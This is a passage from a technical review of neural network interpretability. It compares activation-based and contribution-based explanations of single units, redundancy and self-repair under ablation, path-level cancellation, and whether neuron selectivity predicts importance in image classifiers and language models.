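*Grad-SAE* (2025) uses gradients to select units rather than inputs. It ranks SAE latents using the output's gradient, to find which of the latents that fire also influence the output.

### Finding patterns in contributions

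To look for structure in channels' contributions, Melander and colleagues ran the image classifier ResNet-50 on 50,000 images and used integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel contributed to the score of the top-ranked class. At every layer they analyzed, a few channels accounted for a larger share of the total contribution than of the total activation. Much of the activation on an image therefore contributes little to the model's answer.

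They also separated each channel's positive contributions from its negative ones. In early layers, a channel that strongly supported the answer at some positions in the image usually opposed it strongly at others. This pattern weakened in later layers, where channels tended to either mostly support the answer or mostly oppose it. A short description such as "supports *violin*" should therefore fit a late channel better than an early one.

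Their method, contribution decomposition (CODEC), trains a sparse autoencoder on contributions instead of activations. For each image, it approximates the list of channel contributions c as

ĉ = Dz

Each column of D is a mode, a set of channels that tend to contribute together, and z records how strongly each mode is present in the image. Most entries of z are zero. The autoencoder doesn't receive the images' class labels.

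The resulting modes nevertheless matched individual classes better than modes learned from activations, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues then took the mode that best matched a class and removed its main channels. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best-matching modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but had little effect on other classes. Across classes, modes learned from contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than those learned from activations.

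This comparison favors contributions, because Melander and colleagues calculated them for the top class and then tested the modes by whether the model still chose the right class. A different test, such as whether the model confuses two kinds of spider, might show a smaller lead. The modes also use only positive contributions, although detecting suppression is one of the main reasons to measure contributions. Removing channels this way worked less well in a vision transformer, an image model built from the same kinds of layers as language models.

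CODEC also doesn't produce a written explanation. Melander and colleagues compare modes with class labels and show which parts of an image act through a mode. For two modes associated with violins, these parts included shiny wood and hands, both in pictures of violins and in pictures of other classes. A person still has to look at the pictures and write the explanation.

### How many neurons a behaviour needs

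Explaining units one by one would be hopeless if thousands of them contributed about equally to each prediction. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) measures how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject–verb agreement. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and has to prefer "are" to "is". Each sentence has a counterpart whose subject has the opposite grammatical number, such as "The parent". The measured output is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the incorrect one.

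They ranked neurons by attribution, kept the top k as a circuit, and set all the others to their mean activations. They counted a neuron separately at each token position. The circuit's faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the average logit difference with the whole model (M), with only the circuit intact (C), or with everything ablated (∅). If these are 4, 3.6 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, in which case the same ratio should fall to about zero.

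Earlier comparisons suggested that SAE latents give much smaller circuits than the model's own components. Arora and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the choice of components. Those comparisons used the output of the MLP layer, where multiplication by W₂ has already mixed the neurons together. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The rest of the gap came from the attribution method. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, a method that treats each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. Llama's neurons, for example, use the function SiLU, which multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x. RelP runs the model normally but holds that factor fixed when it calculates gradients. Where the model multiplies two signals, RelP halves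 the gradient so that the product isn't counted twice.

In the earlier example, activation times gradient gave 18 instead of the correct 9. Since a² is a times a, RelP would halve the gradient from 6 to 3. Multiplying that by the activation, which is also 3, gives 9 in one backward pass.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb. This made neurons comparable to latents from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost every comparison, even though integrated gradients used ten backward passes. The main exception was SAEs on the residual stream, where RelP gave no improvement.

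These results make it more practical to explain units by contribution, since a researcher may need only a few hundred explanations for a given behaviour. Arora and colleagues also tested the selected neurons by ablating them in the original model, which partly addresses the worry that attributions are only estimates. But they tested the neurons as a group, on one grammatical choice in sentences built from four templates, so the test doesn't show that each neuron's attribution is accurate, or what any of the 200 neurons does in other text.

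### Scoring an explanation against contributions

A contribution is a number, such as the 3 that a unit added to the logit of "war". It does not show what the unit responded to or what else it promoted. A researcher can adapt simulation scoring to judge a written explanation by contributions. The simulator receives the explanation, a text and some candidate next tokens, and predicts how much the unit raises or lowers the logit of each candidate. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real contributions.

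Such a score would reward very different explanations than the usual score does. In the three-input example, the activations were 10, 6 and 2 and the contributions were 1, 3 and 8. If a simulator predicted the activations perfectly, its predictions would have a correlation of −0.97 with the contributions. The score would also distinguish neurons A and B, which have the same activations but opposite effects on "war". If an explanation correctly predicted A's contributions, its predictions would have a correlation of 1 with A's contributions and −1 with B's.

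*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a score of this kind, but for groups of neurons. Its system traces which neurons contribute to a set of answers, sorts those neurons into clusters, and writes two descriptions of each cluster, one of what activates it and one of what it contributes to. None of the other studies in this section scores a written explanation against attributions.

ADAG gives each neuron two lists of numbers for every prompt. The input attribution divides the neuron's activation among the earlier tokens, and the output contribution is its activation times the gradient of each leading candidate token's logit. Arora and colleagues include distant tokens because neurons often depend on them. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed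 most to the correct next token was at an earlier position. A list of tokens that the neuron's vector promotes directly would miss much of this influence across positions.

To form clusters, ADAG calculates how similar neurons are on each list, replaces negative values with zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities. Neurons A and B would have an input similarity of 1 and an output similarity of −1, so their combined similarity would be zero. This largely keeps neurons with opposite effects apart. When Arora and colleagues divided the neurons into 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite contributions, compared with 14.4% when they used k-means, a standard clustering method.

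A small language model writes the input description after reading the prompts with the important tokens marked, and another predicts each token's attribution from that description. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the output description after reading the prompts with the cluster's contribution to each candidate, scaled from −10 to 10. It then predicts those contributions from the description, without seeing the values.

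Arora and colleagues tested this on eight groups of neurons they had already picked out by hand. The groups help the model answer a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. An expert wrote descriptions from the same information, and the same simulators scored both sets of descriptions. The table gives the correlations for five of the groups and the mean of all eight.

| Group | Input, expert | Input, language model | Output, expert | Output, language model |
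|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Mean of all eight | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The language model did about as well as the expert at describing inputs and better at describing outputs. But for each group, Arora and colleagues picked the best of the language model's 20 descriptions using the same score they report. The simulator also made its predictions on the prompts the explainer had read. An explanation could therefore score well by fitting these prompts, without describing what the neurons contribute on other prompts.

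The output scores may also partly reflect the simulator's background knowledge. Given a question about Dallas and the candidates "Austin" and "Houston", a capable language model could predict which logit an important group of neurons raises, even from a vague description. Swapping descriptions between groups would show how much of the score depends on the description.

Ablation gives some independent support. Arora and colleagues ran the whole system with 64 clusters on a set of similar questions, then set clusters to zero on the Dallas question. The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without a cluster labelled "capital city first token", its top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without one labelled "Dallas Texas", "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Ablating a cluster described as suppressing southern capitals raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%. These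 effects fit the labels, though ablating most of the other clusters barely changed the top answers.

### Choices that change a contribution

A unit's contribution depends on the baseline it is measured from. For y = a² at a = 3, integrated gradients give a contribution of 9 from a baseline of 0, 5 from a baseline of 2 and −7 from a baseline of 4. So the same unit on the same input can seem to raise or lower the output.

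A unit at its baseline value gets no credit if the path changes it in a straight line. Lundstrom and colleagues describe this problem for images, where a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero, even if those pixels depict a blackbird. One remedy is to average over several baselines, such as a black image and a white one, or a sample of training images.

Zero is a natural baseline for an SAE latent, which is off most of the time, but less so for a neuron whose activation is rarely exactly zero. In their work on verbs, Arora and colleagues first used the neuron's activation on the counterpart sentence as the baseline. This singles out neurons that distinguish "parents" from "parent". A neuron with the same activation on both gets no credit, even if it makes verbs in general more likely. Swapping activations also misses such a neuron. When they repeated the experiment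 without counterpart sentences, they used a baseline of zero, which can credit it.

Contributions also depend on which output the researcher chooses. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that fire on buttons. On a picture of a remote control, the channels for round buttons supported the prediction "remote control", and a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. On a picture of a laptop, with "laptop" as the class, the signs were almost reversed. An explanation therefore has to specify the prediction as well as the direction of the effect, since the same channel can support one prediction and count against another.

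Combining several outputs into one can hide a unit's effect. ADAG first selects neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. If a neuron adds 2 to "Austin" and subtracts 2 from "Houston", its contribution to the sum is zero, so ADAG can discard the neuron without describing it, although it clearly affects which answer scores higher. Contributions can also overstate a neuron's effect. A neuron that adds 2 to every logit has a large contribution to each but doesn't change the model's probabilities, which depend only on differences between logits. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a neuron's mean contribution across all classes from its contribution to each class.

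The choice of texts matters for the same reason as in activation-based explanations. ADAG's clusters come from questions about state capitals, so a cluster that helps the model "say a capital" there may do something else in a recipe. Contributions measured on a broad sample of text would be more representative, but most units contribute little to any one prediction, so the sample would have to be large to include the cases where a given unit matters.

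Some attribution methods also leave out certain routes by which a neuron can affect the output. An attention layer computes how much information to take from each earlier token, and RelP holds these amounts fixed when it calculates gradients. Suppose a neuron's only effect is to make a later attention layer attend to "Dallas" instead of "Houston". Ablating the neuron could change the answer, but its RelP attribution would be zero.

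## The view that single units are too small to carry a causal explanation

Some researchers think that effects belong to groups of units, or to paths that run through many units from input to output, so a good causal explanation of a single unit may not exist. The causal tests described so far mostly assume instead that one unit has an effect that a sentence could describe. If these researchers are right, an explanation that fails a causal test might still be as good as any text about that unit could be, and the mistake was to single out that unit. Huang and colleagues lean towards this view after finding no task in which swapping one neuron changed GPT-2 XL's answer as expected. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, go further and hold that paths, rather than units, raise or lower an output.

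### Units that can stand in for each other

Take the earlier example of an output that is the sum of two activations, capped at 1:

y = min(a₁ + a₂, 1)

As before, both activations are 1, and removing either unit alone leaves y unchanged, but removing both lowers y to 0. The gradient is zero for both units because a small change in either activation leaves the sum above the cap. The explanation "unit 1 raises y" would therefore fail both an ablation test and an activation-times-gradient test, even though unit 1 raises y whenever unit 2 is inactive.

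Shapley values, which come from game theory, give both units some credit. Imagine switching the units on one at a time in a random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount by which the output rises when its turn comes:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

n is the number of units, and v(S) is the output when only the units in the set S keep their activations and the rest are set to zero. The sum covers every set S that excludes unit i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before i. In the example, whichever unit comes first raises y from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients.

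These values add up to the total change in the output, but they don't show that the units are redundant. The table compares the capped sum with two other functions that also equal 1 when both activations are 1. It also lists the interaction between the units, which *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the effect of removing both units minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

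| Output | Fall without one unit | Fall without both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(a₁ + a₂, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (a₁ + a₂)/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| max(a₁ + a₂ − 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

In the first row either unit is enough, in the second each contributes half the output, and in the third the output needs both. A sentence about the pair, such as "y is high if either unit is active", could distinguish these cases, but the credit given to each unit can't, because it is 0.5 in all three.

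### Removing pairs of units

In an early experiment on redundancy, described in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a very small network to classify handwritten digits. It had 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. They then removed units from the first layer, singly and in pairs. For some pairs, removing both units did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. For instance, more than half of the sixes were still classified correctly when either unit 12 or unit 19 was removed alone, but were misclassified when both were removed.

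Meyes and colleagues took this as a sign that the network represents some features redundantly, but accuracy is a poor measure of redundancy. Suppose the correct digit leads by 3 logits and each of two units adds 2 to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 1, and removing both leaves a deficit of 1. The two effects add up exactly, with no redundancy, yet the network makes a mistake only when both units are removed. The paper also illustrates the effect with selected pairs, which doesn't show how common it is.

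### Language models that compensate for lost parts

Later experiments measured logits directly in much larger models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a 7-billion-parameter language model recalled facts, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated, including the effect of any changes in later layers.

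McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation should also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed much more than usual, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also helped to limit the damage by lowering it less after the ablation. In the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers therefore warned against concluding from a small ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

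Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation, usually called self-repair, on ordinary text and after ablating single attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer). It occurred in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. They identified two causes:

- Ablating a head usually shrinks the residual stream. The final normalization then scales up everything that remains, which on a rough estimate made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.
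- A few later neurons normally counteract the head. If the head adds x to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both amounts, and the logit falls by only 0.3x.

In the second case, the head's effect could be x or 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found it unclear what the "true effect" of such a component would be, and they doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

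In 2026, Gong and colleagues examined more closely which parts compensate for which, using a behaviour of GPT-2 small that earlier researchers had mapped in detail. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do most to copy the right name to the output. Ablating all three lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their direct contribution. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

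Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on in response to damage. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false and looked for units that respond when the neurons most responsible for the verdict lose their signal. Most of the responding units were counterweights, which already oppose the correct verdict in the intact model and oppose it proportionally less as the main neurons' signal weakens, much like the neuron that subtracts 0.7x. Of the 81 units they tested downstream of the main neurons, 68 responded reliably in this way or the reverse, and 52 of those were counterweights.

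If this holds beyond true/false questions, self-repair is less of a problem for explanations of single units, because a counterweight has a steady role that a researcher could describe without breaking the model. But an accurate description would have to name the neurons that the counterweight counteracts. Describing it only as "opposes the verdict" would sometimes be wrong, because many counterweights switched to supporting the verdict when the signal of those neurons changed enough.

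### Paths that cancel inside a single unit

A unit can also look unimportant because it raises and lowers the output at the same time. To detect this, Liu and colleagues divide a unit's contribution among the paths that pass through it. A path goes from one input to the output through one unit in each layer, and its contribution is

C = ∫₀¹ (∂A_L/∂A_{L−1}) ⋯ (∂A₂/∂A₁)(∂A₁/∂A₀)(dA₀/dt) dt

Here A₀ is the input where the path starts, A_L is the output, and the other terms are the activations of the units in between. The variable t moves the whole input from the baseline to its real value, as in integrated gradients. The product of derivatives measures how much of a small change at the start reaches the output along this path. Adding up all the paths through a unit gives its conductance, the measure described in the previous section, and adding up all the paths in the network gives the total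 change in the output.

Their worked example is a network with two inputs that computes

d = a + b − ab

Both inputs feed d directly and also feed a hidden unit c, which supplies the term −ab. Liu and colleagues compare path contribution with Shapley values and with path patching, which gives some paths the baseline input and the others the real one. "Remove one" patches only the path being studied, and "keep one" patches every path except that one. The table gives the values of their formulas for a = 1, b = 2 and a baseline of zero, so that d is 1.

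| Path | Path contribution | Remove one | Keep one | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| b → c → d | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| b → d | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |

Removing one path at a time counts the product ab twice, and keeping one at a time never counts it, so neither column adds up to the real output. Path contributions and Shapley values both split the product equally. They agree here because the network has a simple form, but Liu and colleagues note that they can differ elsewhere. Shapley values take far more computation because they require testing each of the k paths with all 2^(k−1) combinations of the others.

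In this example, input a raises d by 1 directly and lowers it by 1 through c, so its total contribution is zero. A researcher who measured only the total would conclude that a doesn't matter. Ablation would correct this mistake, because setting a to zero raises d from 1 to 2. But if b were zero, the same ablation would lower d from 1 to 0. The total contribution of zero is the average of these opposite effects, and neither "a raises d" nor "a lowers d" describes both.

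Liu and colleagues found similar cancellation in a trained classifier of handwritten digits with three hidden layers of 128 neurons each. Neuron 13 in the first hidden layer was active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the logit for "3". Its 16,384 paths to that logit included large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled. Path patching supported this, since patching all of the neuron's positive paths at once, or all of its negative ones, changed the output by close to the sum of those paths' contributions.

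They had picked this neuron because its activation and contribution were only weakly related, so they repeated the analysis for the whole layer, over every combination of input digit and output logit. Some small contributions came from strong paths that cancelled and others from paths that were all weak. To measure cancellation, they divided the combined size of all the positive and negative contributions by the size of the net contribution. This ratio was about three times as high for full paths as for the neuron's direct connections to the next layer. Some increase was likely, because splitting a quantity more finely can never reduce the combined size of its parts, but a tripling suggests that a lot of cancellation happens beyond the next layer.

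Paths may not be easier to explain than units. In a classifier of the same size, fewer than 0.1% of the paths account for half of the output, compared with nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. But the network has over a billion paths, so 0.1% is more than a million, while 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons. The method is also hard to apply to individual neurons in language models, because storing the derivatives between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, would take 2.5 terabytes.

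### Units with large effects of their own

Some single units have clear effects despite redundancy and cancellation. In the small digit classifier, removing unit 12 alone lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and removing unit 19 mainly affected the digit 1. That layer had only 20 units, so each did a large share of the computation, but Ahmad and colleagues report similar effects in modern language models. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one neuron accounted for 52.7% of the model's preference for the correct verdict on true and false statements. In three other models, a pair of neurons accounted for 54% to 57%. The Llama neuron's effect is also easy to describe because its vector promotes "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false".

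They measured this by replacing the neuron's activation with its activation on a matching statement of the opposite truth value. Huang and colleagues tried the same kind of swap on single neurons without success. Part of the difference may be that they counted a swap as successful only if the model's answer changed. In Llama, the swap reduced the correct verdict's lead, summed across a true statement and its false partner, from 7.78 to 3.67 logits. On average the model still favoured the correct verdict, so an all-or-nothing measure would have missed much of the effect. The task also matters, because one neuron can separate true from false by being high or low, but it would have more trouble determining which of fifty capitals the model names.

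An explanation of one unit may fail a test because the explanation is wrong, the task doesn't involve the unit, or the measure is too strict. The failure alone therefore doesn't establish that the unit is too small to explain. To establish that, a researcher needs evidence that the unit works jointly with others, such as a strong interaction with another particular unit.

### Testing an explanation of a group

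Ablation and swapping extend to groups fairly easily, since the researcher can change every unit in the group at once. Steering a group also requires choosing how much to change each unit, because raising ten units by the same amount may produce a combination of activations that never occurs in normal text.

The simplest way to compute a group's attribution is to add up its members' contributions. With integrated gradients, the redundant pair gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which matches the effect of removing both. Activation times gradient still gives zero. A sum can also hide opposite effects. The earlier neurons A and B push "war" in opposite directions, so their contributions would sum to zero. It is therefore safer to report the positive and negative parts separately.

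An explanation of a group of units can be wrong about when the group fires or what it does, just like an explanation of one unit, but it can also be wrong about which units belong together. Adding a hundred inactive neurons to a group doesn't change the effect of ablating it, so the explanation could still score well with them included. ADAG, described in the previous section, doesn't solve this problem, because it scores descriptions of clusters by how well they predict each cluster's contributions. A fuller test would ask a judge to predict, from the explanation, what happens when the researcher removes only some of the units. Given the explanation "Either of these units is enough to produce 'war'", the judge should predict almost no change when the researcher removes one unit and a large change when the researcher removes both.

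Gong and colleagues don't score written explanations, but their checks on a chosen group of attention heads could serve as a model. They used their method, CoAx, to pick eight heads as likely backups for the three name-copying heads, and then compared these with other choices of eight:

| Test | CoAx heads | Heads with the largest effect after the main ones are gone | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
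| Further fall in the right name's lead when the chosen heads cannot compensate | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Gap between the circuit's response to damage and the full model's | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Difference in output from removing the documented backups | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

In the first test, a large fall means that the heads carried out the repair. In the other two, a lower number is better. The heads with the largest remaining effects did best on the second test but poorly on the first and third, so a researcher who ran only the second test would have preferred the wrong group.

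### Choosing the group

The 6,400 neurons in one layer of GPT-2 XL form about 20 million pairs, and those in the whole model form about 47 billion. Testing every pair on even one text is impractical, and pairwise tests would miss any effect that appears only when three or more units are removed. Computing exact Shapley values is also impractical because it requires the model's output for every possible set of units.

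CoAx avoids most of these combinations by starting from a group of components that the researcher already knows about. It ablates every other component twice, once in the intact model and once with the known group removed, and ranks the components by how much the effect grows. In the capped sum, removing unit 2 has no effect while unit 1 is present, but lowers the output by 1 once unit 1 is gone. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a component's effect combines all its interactions with the known group, including those among three or more components, so researchers don't have to measure them separately.

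On the name task, a documented backup ranked above another head about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. CoAx scores agreed with separately measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also needs a known group to start from, and Gong and colleagues tested it on attention heads, which are far fewer than neurons in a model.

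Another option is to group units with similar contributions, as ADAG does. This can bring together redundant units that are active at the same time, but it would leave out a backup that stays inactive until another unit fails, because that backup contributes nothing in the intact model.

Making the group larger reduces the risk of leaving out a partner, but at some point the explanation stops being useful. When Huang and colleagues swapped every neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 XL, the answers changed as expected. "The first layer carries the year" may well be a correct causal explanation, but it doesn't help anyone decide which neurons to edit.

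## Whether firing predicts effect

If a unit's activation were a reliable guide to its effect, most of the disagreement so far would matter little in practice. Researchers could keep judging explanations by how well they predict firing, which takes much less compute, and expect the best ones to be informative about effects too. Whether this works depends on whether they want firing to predict which of a model's units matter most, on which inputs a given unit matters, or what it does to the output on those inputs.

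### Selective neurons in image classifiers

The earliest of these experiments compared units with each other. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neurons that respond almost exclusively to one kind of object are important for recognizing that object. Such neurons are easy to describe, and their selectivity suggests that they should be important.

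They borrowed a measure of class selectivity from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_−max is its mean activation on all other classes. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5. A unit that fires for only one class scores 1, and one with the same average for every class scores 0.

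Morcos and colleagues then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose. In convolutional networks, they treated each channel as one unit. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095, and many highly selective units did almost no damage when removed. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a much larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

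Most of the negative correlation between selectivity and damage came from early layers, and in later layers the two were unrelated. Pooling the layers may also have exaggerated the correlation, because units in early layers were less selective and removing them did more damage. This difference between layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer.

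Morcos and colleagues got similar results with mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units, or on the inputs that activate a unit most, may be misleading. But they tested selectivity only for classes. A unit can respond very selectively to fur or wheels and still have low class selectivity, because many classes have fur or wheels.

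### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed units one at a time from two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet18, and measured the damage to each class separately. They had trained the classifiers to recognize either 1,000 kinds of object or 365 kinds of place.

One unit in AlexNet's fifth layer responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy at classifying places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfalls by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

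The overall figure hides these losses because it is an average over classes. A fall of 23 points in one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Suppose that removing a selective unit costs one class 30 points and leaves the others unchanged, while removing an unselective unit costs every class half a point:

| Unit removed | Largest fall for any class | Fall in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
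| Selective | 30 points | 0.08 points |
| Unselective | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |

The unselective unit is about six times as important when measured by overall accuracy, but the selective unit is 60 times as important when measured by the largest fall in accuracy for any class. Zhou and colleagues found this kind of reversal in AlexNet. Removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less, as Morcos and colleagues had reported, but it reduced accuracy more for the class most affected.

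This accounts for much of the conflict between the two studies, though probably not all of it. The digits and CIFAR-10 have ten classes each, so a 30-point fall in one class would lower the average by 3 points, which is much easier to notice. The relationship between selectivity and damage to individual classes is also fairly loose. Zhou and colleagues call selectivity a good predictor of the damage to the worst-affected class. In the review *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), two of whom worked on the earlier study, put the size of this correlation at about 0.22 and call it relatively weak. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

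Looking only at the worst-affected class also makes every unit look more important than it is, because almost any change to a network will hurt at least one of the 365 classes by chance. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by removing random combinations of units, each corresponding to one direction in the layer's activations. This hurt the worst-affected class less than removing single units did, so chance doesn't explain the whole effect.

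Selectivity was more useful for predicting *which* class would be most affected. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet. From a unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, it predicted which class would lose the most accuracy without that unit. On units from two other copies, it was right 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. The images that make a unit fire are therefore a fair guide to which classes depend on it, although its degree of selectivity poorly predicts how much accuracy would be lost without it.

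Of the properties compared, only the total size of a unit's weights was associated with greater damage on both measures. Calculating it doesn't require running any images through the network.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses a selective unit, but it doesn't show whether the network needed to develop such units. It can also miss a property that several redundant units share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by changing the training. They minimized

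loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalizes selective units, and a positive α rewards them. Leavitt and Morcos tried this on three networks. VGG16 here means a network similar to the standard model of that name.

| Network and dataset | Change in mean selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant change |
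| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 2.5 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Divided by about 20 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 5 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Divided by 10 | Down about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered the networks' accuracy. For ResNet18, even the smallest reward lowered it significantly, and a large reward brought accuracy down to about 25%.

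A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore looked for the most selective combinations and found that selectivity had fallen there too, so the penalty had evidently suppressed selectivity in general.

These results are strong evidence that an image classifier can do well without many class-selective units. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary network, which was trained without such a penalty and may rely on its selective units. For example, Zhou and colleagues' bed unit mattered for recognizing bedrooms, even if another network could have recognized them without such a unit.

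The kind of selectivity also seems to matter. Leavitt and Morcos mention an experiment by Ukita in which removing neurons selective for the orientation of edges did more damage than removing less selective ones. Dalvi and colleagues found the same for neurons selective for linguistic features. But when Donnelly and Roegiest removed a well-known neuron that responds to the sentiment of a text, the results were mixed. None of these findings supports a general rule that the neurons with the clearest firing patterns are either the most or the least important.

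### Activation and relevance

For explaining a single unit, it is more useful to know whether its effect on the model's output is largest on the inputs where it fires most. If it is, an explainer that reads the unit's top-activating examples at least sees the inputs where the unit matters most.

Achtibat and colleagues compared activation with relevance, the share of a prediction that their method passes back to a unit. They reported two correlations from an intermediate layer of a ResNet image classifier. Because they measure different things, neither is a general figure for how well activation predicts effect:

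- The correlation of 0.111 compares neurons. Achtibat and colleagues took all the neurons in one channel, calculated each neuron's mean activation and mean relevance, and correlated the two.
- The correlation of 0.547 concerns one strongly activating neuron. It compares that neuron's activation with its relevance, apparently from one image to the next.

The neurons in a channel all respond to the same pattern at different positions, so the low correlation of 0.111 means that the positions where the pattern is strongest on average are generally not the ones that contribute most to the classifier's predictions. The higher figure means that a neuron's activation gives some information about when it is relevant, but if the relationship is linear, activation accounts for only about 30% of the variation in relevance.

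Some positive correlation was likely from the start, because the method gives a neuron relevance in proportion to its contribution to the next layer, which is proportional to its activation. The two figures cover only one channel and one neuron, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

Achtibat and colleagues explain the gap with a later neuron that receives a positive input from one neuron and a negative input from another. In a simple version of their example, its output is

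y = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

If x₁ is 10 and x₂ is 12, both neurons fire strongly, but y is 0 and neither gets any relevance. If x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, y is 2. With that output as the relevance to be divided, the first neuron gets 3 and the second gets −1. Ranking inputs by activation would put the first case on top for both neurons, although their relevance there is zero. (Ablation would give a different verdict on the second neuron, since setting x₂ to zero in the first case raises y from 0 to 10.)

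### How much the sensitivity has to vary

The contribution formula, c(x) = a(x)g(x), makes it possible to work out how good a proxy activation can be. Take the inputs on which a unit fires and raises the output, so that a and g are both positive. Then

log c = log a + log g

Suppose first that the activation a and the sensitivity g vary independently. If V_a and V_g are the variances of their logarithms, the correlation between log activation and log contribution is

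1 / √(1 + V_g/V_a)

If the sensitivity never changes, the correlation is 1. If the logarithm of the sensitivity has half the standard deviation of the logarithm of the activation, the correlation is 0.89. It falls to 0.71 if the two standard deviations are equal and to 0.32 if the sensitivity's is three times as large.

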